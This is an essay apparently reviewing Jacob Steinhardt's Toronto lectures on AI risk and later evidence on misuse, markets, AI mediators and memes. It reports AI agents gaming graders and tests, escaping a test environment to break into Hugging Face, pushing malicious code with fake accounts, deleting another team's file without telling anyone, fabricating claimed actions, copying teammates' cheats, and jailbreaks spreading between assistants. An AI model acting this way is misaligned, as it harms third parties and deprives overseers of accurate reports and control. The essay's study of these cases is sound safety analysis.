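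Developers would see the traffic program's failures and fix them, but they may not catch a more capable system's failures early enough. The sudden shifts that Pan and his co-authors found suggest that a system may behave well until it passes some threshold of ability. Engineers can restart a simulation, but they might not get that chance with a system that can copy itself and resist correction.

### Evidence since the lectures

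In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training can make a model aim for the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rather than for what its developers want. Normally nobody can tell which aim a model has, because either one leads to good behaviour as long as the grader rewards it.

To separate the two, the researchers gave two copies of a model false beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the second copy's said the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

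The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had broken its promise at about the same rate as the 87 per cent before reading any documents, so that figure is not evidence that the documents corrupted it. The drop to 9 per cent matters more, because the model became honest when it "believed" that honesty would score well.

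This is much closer to an aim than anything in the on-ramp case, because the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. It also suggests that a model could pass safety tests for the wrong reason. But Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and the fear of takeover depends more on the second kind. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would have.

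Reward hacking now also occurs outside simulated highways. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

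The same month, AISI found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was deliberately enabled, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

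Mythos 5 may simply have mistaken its targets for part of the exercise. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often did reason that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A mistake therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the attack wasn't a bid for power either. Anthropic reviewed a series of such incidents and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness "in the narrow pursuit of a task". This sounds like the behaviour of the traffic program, but in a system with far more ways to act.

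Pan and his co-authors found that the problem grows with ability, but later results are mixed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case of cheating that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and told nobody.

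Developers can apparently keep cheating rare in a very capable model, at least where testers are looking for it. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier model in the same line attacked forbidden targets more often than its predecessors had. Low rates are also hard to interpret. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists evidence that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which testers may miss. Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replayed incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

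*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment on coordination with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Agents could see their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat pass, 94 per cent cheated too, and 34 per cent still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. This imitation falls well short of the planned cooperation that Steinhardt's argument requires, but it undermines the hope that a group of agents will keep its members honest.

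### The odds of extinction

Steinhardt told the audience he was a "worried optimist". He put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 per cent and the chance that it brings immense economic value and "radical prosperity" at 50 per cent. When asked about this at the news conference, Hinton called himself a "worried pessimist" and put the risk at around 20 per cent.

According to CKOM, Hinton based his reasoning on research that he said shows normal, healthy people badly underestimate the risk of terrible events, while mildly depressed people get it about right. He counts himself among the mildly depressed. Psychologists call this idea depressive realism, and attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. Much of the research tests how well people judge their own control over simple events in a laboratory, which is very different from judging the odds of something that has never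 happened. Even if Hinton is right about the bias, it would justify raising Steinhardt's figure, but not doubling it.

The press reports give no date for these odds and don't describe the other 40 per cent of outcomes, which could range from mild disappointment to a permanent dictatorship. That share could be larger than 40 per cent, since radical prosperity and extinction could both happen, one after the other. It is also unclear how much of the 10 per cent comes from misalignment and how much from people misusing AI, for example to build a biological weapon, a danger Steinhardt raised the same evening. If most of it comes from misuse, he may have thought an AI takeover quite unlikely.

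The following summer, Hinton gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, in an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He had given the same figure in Toronto, but without a time frame. A catastrophe might not kill everyone, so his estimate of the chance of extinction within those 20 years could be much lower.

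## The second lecture on misuse, markets, mediators and memes

On the second evening, Steinhardt spoke more about what people and companies do with AI systems than about what the systems might do by themselves. He divided the talk into four topics: misuse, markets, mediators and memes. The Global Risk Institute describes all four as areas of risk, but mediators are mostly a remedy, which Steinhardt proposed chiefly for misuse.

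### Misuse

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals depend on the model's weights, the same internal numbers that everything else it has learned depends on, so further training can weaken the refusals while leaving the model's knowledge in place. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware download and fine-tune the model. Steinhardt showed how people could adapt released models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation through deepfakes. He compared the irresponsible release of models to distributing uranium.

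The comparison with uranium fits biological weapons better than cyberattacks. Someone with uranium still has to enrich it and build a bomb, and someone who gets information about pathogens from a model still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. A cyberattack needs only computers, so a model that can carry one out is closer to a finished weapon. Uranium is also scarce, and inspectors can weigh it, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing and its developer can't take it back after release. But most people who download a model presumably want help with ordinary work, while hardly anyone has an innocent use for uranium at home.

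Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent misuse either. Transluce, the non-profit lab Steinhardt founded that October, later found that small specialised models could get past the safeguards on weapons-related questions in every leading system it tested. The gap between open and closed models is therefore narrower than the uranium comparison suggests. There is still a gap, because a company can fix weaknesses and cut off suspicious customers when a model runs on its own servers, but not when a copy runs on someone else's machine.

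As an example of misuse that had already happened, Steinhardt discussed a fraud against Arup, the British engineering company behind the Sydney Opera House. Earlier in 2024, fraudsters had used deepfakes to pose as Arup's chief financial officer and persuaded a worker to hand over US$25 million. According to iNFOnews.ca, Steinhardt said he had been trained to watch for scams and would probably have confirmed the request before paying, "but I'm not sure". Criminals have also used deepfakes in calls to families, posing as a relative who urgently needs money.

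At dinner the night before, he had told Global News about a worse possibility. He said people were already making fake emergency calls with cloned voices on a small scale, and that a large number of these calls could disrupt an entire emergency response system. This seems plausible even if the fakes are imperfect, because a dispatcher who suspects that half the calls are fake still has to work out which ones are real, and someone could die if the dispatcher gets it wrong.

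But none of these cases is much evidence for or against releasing language models. Cloning a voice or a face takes a different kind of software. Stricter rules on the weights of large language models would not have prevented Arup's loss, though a phone call to the real finance chief might have. Judging whether to release weights requires knowing how much a fine-tuned model adds to what a criminal can already do with search engines, existing hacking tools and a closed chatbot. That probably differs a great deal between fraud and biological weapons.

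### Markets

Steinhardt next discussed unhealthy concentration in the AI market. His examples were recommender systems, which choose the next video or post to show someone, and virtual companions that companies design to be addictive.

A recommender system typically learns from what people click on and how long they stay. People tend to click on things they agree with, so the system shows them more of the same and reinforces their beliefs. This resembles reward hacking, but a company that earns money from attention may want this result even though it harms users, and better engineering won't solve that conflict of interest.

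Concentration has a separate cause, the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. A company with 100 million customers can recover that by charging each of them $10, while a company with a million customers would have to charge $1,000. The smaller company can train a cheaper model, but its product will be worse. Steinhardt concluded that a few companies were bound to dominate, leaving users with less choice and less knowledge of how the systems work. He proposed open-source models and public oversight to counter this.

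Open-source models would do more to reduce concentration than to reduce addiction. Companies competing for the same lonely customers may have more reason to make their AI companions hard to leave than a monopoly would, and free models make it cheaper to enter that business. Oversight is the more promising remedy for addiction, since a regulator or an outside tester can examine how a companion behaves regardless of how many companies make them.

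Publishing model weights to reduce market concentration also conflicts with the uranium comparison, since uranium is too dangerous to give away, even to break up a cartel. The institute reports both of Steinhardt's positions without explaining how he reconciled them, but the word "irresponsible" leaves room for a policy consistent with both. A developer could fine-tune a new model for harmful purposes before release, as an attacker would, and publish the weights only if the result was not dangerous. This would keep the most capable models closed, so it would do least about concentration at the top of the market, where training costs are highest.

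The policy gets harder to apply as models improve, because more of them will fail such a test if Steinhardt was right about hacking. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. The OpenAI models that broke into the UK institute's hardened network did so with their safeguards switched off. Once an open-weight model is that capable, its users can remove the safeguards themselves, and a cautious American developer cannot stop a competitor elsewhere from releasing such a model.

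Outsiders can examine open weights, a benefit that the uranium comparison leaves out. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a project Steinhardt co-wrote, searched six open-weight models for strange or harmful replies to a single message. One method used the models' internals to evolve messages towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated and tested messages in bulk. The researchers published more than 175,000 transcripts showing over 1,300 patterns. One model made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout, another replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma, and some encouraged self-harm. The patterns' frequency ranged from about 1 per cent of replies to nearly all of them.

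The researchers were looking for such behaviour, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet it. The catalogue leaves out closed models, so it doesn't show that open ones are worse. But companies that build products on someone else's free model may inherit its odd behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues couldn't explain why the model switched to Russian. The cause may be in its training data, which developers often keep private even when they release a model's weights.

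### Mediators

Steinhardt called AI systems that explain complicated data to people and watch for harmful activity "mediators". He suggested using them to monitor other AI, detect fake content and improve cyber defence.

The main case for them is that an AI agent can produce more text in a day than its owner will ever read. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) gives a small but clear example. On Terminal-Bench, a test of complex command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce ran the test again, found a gap of 11.4 points, and gave the logs to Docent, its AI tool for analysing what agents do. In under an hour, Docent traced the gap to a time limit that was not in the test's instructions. The newer model ran out of time in 49 per cent of runs and the older one in 29 per cent. On tasks where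 neither ran out of time, the newer model was 7 points ahead.

That last comparison leaves out many of the slowest tasks, so it doesn't settle which model is better. But people can easily confirm that a run hit a time limit, so they could check Docent's explanation without trusting Docent. Mediators are most useful in cases like this, where the answer is hard to find but easy to check.

In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), Sarah Schwettmann, who founded Transluce with Steinhardt, set out a more ambitious version. She wants to train specialised agents on large amounts of safety data, so that they learn which situations make other systems fail and can measure how close a system is to failing in actual use. She hopes oversight will then improve as fast as the models do.

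At the Toronto dinner, Steinhardt conceded to Global News that there may be problems with using AI to police AI, but he was convinced it was the best solution available. He didn't name the problems. One is that a monitor may share the blind spots of the system it watches, especially if the same developer made both. Another is that any system under pressure to satisfy a monitor may find unintended ways to do so.

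His own laboratory has since run into the second problem. In the WeirdChat project, an automated search looked for replies that an AI judge would classify as harmful. Early on, the judge classified advice to apply ice to the skin as encouraging self-harm, and the search exploited errors of this kind, much as the traffic program exploited average speed. The researchers fixed this by reading transcripts, marking the judge's mistakes and revising its instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. This works as long as people can recognise the right answer. It wouldn't help with a system whose work no person could evaluate, which is the case Steinhardt's forecasts make most pressing.

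Hinton had described a different solution for fake video on Monday, the first day of the lectures. He used to think that the world could label AI-generated material, but had come to think it more realistic to confirm that real material is real. A political advertisement could carry something like a QR code leading to a website with an identical video, and then, CKOM quoted him as saying, "all you have to do is know that that website is real".

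This is a better idea than labelling, because a forger has no reason to label a forgery. It also avoids the contest between detectors and forgers, in which forgers can test their next attempt against each improved detector. But it only works for publishers who want to vouch for what they publish. A politician caught on camera taking a bribe won't post the footage on an official site, and the bystander who filmed it may have no site that anyone trusts. A genuine advertisement can also contain lies. Arup's worker was dealing with an impostor rather than a published video, so there was no original to check against.

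Steinhardt proposed countering impostors by verifying people's digital identity before high-impact actions. For instance, a finance chief might have to approve any large transfer with a cryptographic key, which someone faking the chief's face wouldn't have. The bank or laboratory supplier would do the checking, so it would still work against a criminal running a modified model at home. It would be little use on an emergency line, since dispatchers can't turn away callers who fail to prove their identity.

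Identity checks also reduce privacy. Whoever runs them can build a record of who did what, which thieves may steal and governments may demand. Whistleblowers and dissidents depend on being able to act anonymously, and some people have no usable documents. There are ways to prove a single fact, such as being a real person, without revealing anything else, and these would limit the privacy loss. Restricting the checks to high-impact actions would limit it further. Much then depends on who decides which actions count, because moving money is easy to classify but publishing to a large audience is very hard.

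### Memes

A meme, in the original sense, is an idea or habit that spreads as people copy it. Steinhardt closed the lecture by suggesting that ideas and habits could spread among AI systems in a similar way. He was concerned that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, could spread and let one AI manipulate another. He also predicted that interacting systems could develop their own memes, in the form of ideologies or behaviours that no person designed.

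The prediction about ideologies was speculation, but the concern about jailbreaks already had some support. Earlier in 2024, Ben Nassi of Cornell Tech and two colleagues had shown in a laboratory that a prompt called Morris II could copy itself from one AI email assistant to the next.

Since then, researchers have found a way for traits to spread that Steinhardt doesn't seem to have described. Shallow Review's *Model psychopathology* lists the study, *Subliminal Learning*, among its finds about odd behaviour in language models. In its best-known experiment, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers that never referred to them. When the researchers fine-tuned a second model on those lists, that model came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point, so unrelated models would not pass on traits this way. It also requires training, so two chatbots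 would not pass on traits this way just by exchanging messages. Still, companies often train models on text that other models wrote, and someone screening lists like these for bad content would see only numbers.

The "spiral personas" of 2025 may be the nearest thing so far to an AI ideology. Transluce cites them as behaviour that even experts struggled to predict. Some chatbots took on a mystical character preoccupied with spirals and hidden awakenings, and some users posted prompts meant to bring out the same character in other chatbots. The personas fit the idea of a meme quite well, except that people did the copying. Without those people, the character would usually have vanished when the conversation ended, because a model doesn't learn from a chat unless its developer trains on it or the software saves notes for later.

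Agents that work together can see each other's output, so ideas can spread between them without a human passing them on. In Vaid's experiment with more than 20,000 agents, most of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed copied it. But those agents stood to gain from the cheat. Nobody has shown that a useless belief, like a superstition, will spread and last in the same way.

The institute's summary mentions no remedy for memes. The owl experiment suggests that using many unrelated models would help, because a trait that passes only between related models couldn't reach them all. If a few companies dominate, as Steinhardt expected, much of the world's software will run on closely related models.

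### Transluce and testing in public

Rickwood reports that when Steinhardt announced Transluce in Toronto, he argued that AI will have enormous consequences and so "should be built in public". He asked for a public conversation before release about whether AI is safe, with tools that outsiders can check. He did not ask companies to publish all their models.

Transluce gave the reasoning in its founding letter. Even experts can't reliably predict how a new model will behave once people start using it, so someone has to test it. The company that built the model has a commercial interest in the result, so it shouldn't be the main judge. Outside testers need tools that the public has reason to trust, which means publishing the tools and letting others look for faults. The tools must also use AI, because there is far too much material for people to read. Transluce planned to prove its methods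 first on open-weight models, where anyone could repeat the work, and then take the methods to governments and the leading companies.

Transluce's *Research* page lists 29 items. In April 2025 the laboratory reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. By late 2025, more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. More recently, Transluce has looked for AI agents misbehaving on the public internet. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) covers Transluce's report that agents had tried and failed to get into Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Canada's cyber security centre saw no sign that anyone had compromised government systems. Transluce thought the tactics resembled earlier activity it had traced to OpenAI, but did not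 confidently attribute the attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

Transluce's largest test, published on 31 August 2026, measured how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many meant as difficult cases. They held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic, and Transluce checked the judges against human labels.

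The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users find human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. Three older models, GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, did so in 69 to 82 per cent. Most of the remaining problems arose when a user asked for help writing something, such as a farewell note or a story about suicide, and the model treated the request as routine. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that newer models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply, for instance by urging the user to seek support and then supplying the text.

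The large improvement over the older models probably isn't an artefact of the method, since the same simulated users can talk to every model. The percentages don't apply to real life, because so many of the simulated users were hard cases. Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers. The apps that most people used at the time may have had extra safeguards, although Transluce found that the current apps are not generally safer than that interface, apart from displaying banners with sources of help.

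A reader commenting on the founding letter pointed out that once a test is public, companies can train their models to pass it, and the score stops measuring what it was meant to measure. The reader suggested offering tests as a service, so that the tester would at least know how many attempts a company had made. Transluce has released the personas, scoring rules and transcripts from the mental health study, which lets critics check the work but also lets developers train on the material. It could write new personas for each round and withhold them until afterwards, though this would be less open.

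According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 came from employees of Anthropic and 6 per cent from employees of OpenAI, all as personal donations without conditions. It took no money from the companies and, as of November 2026, had done no paid evaluations. It also bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. These are sensible rules, and Transluce has published results that embarrass both companies, including the figures for Anthropic's Opus 4. But it still relies on people who work for two of the companies it tests for more than a third of its income. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about independence across the field of outside evaluation, and about the state of its science. The mental health study also needed data and special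 access that the companies had agreed to give, and they could refuse next time.
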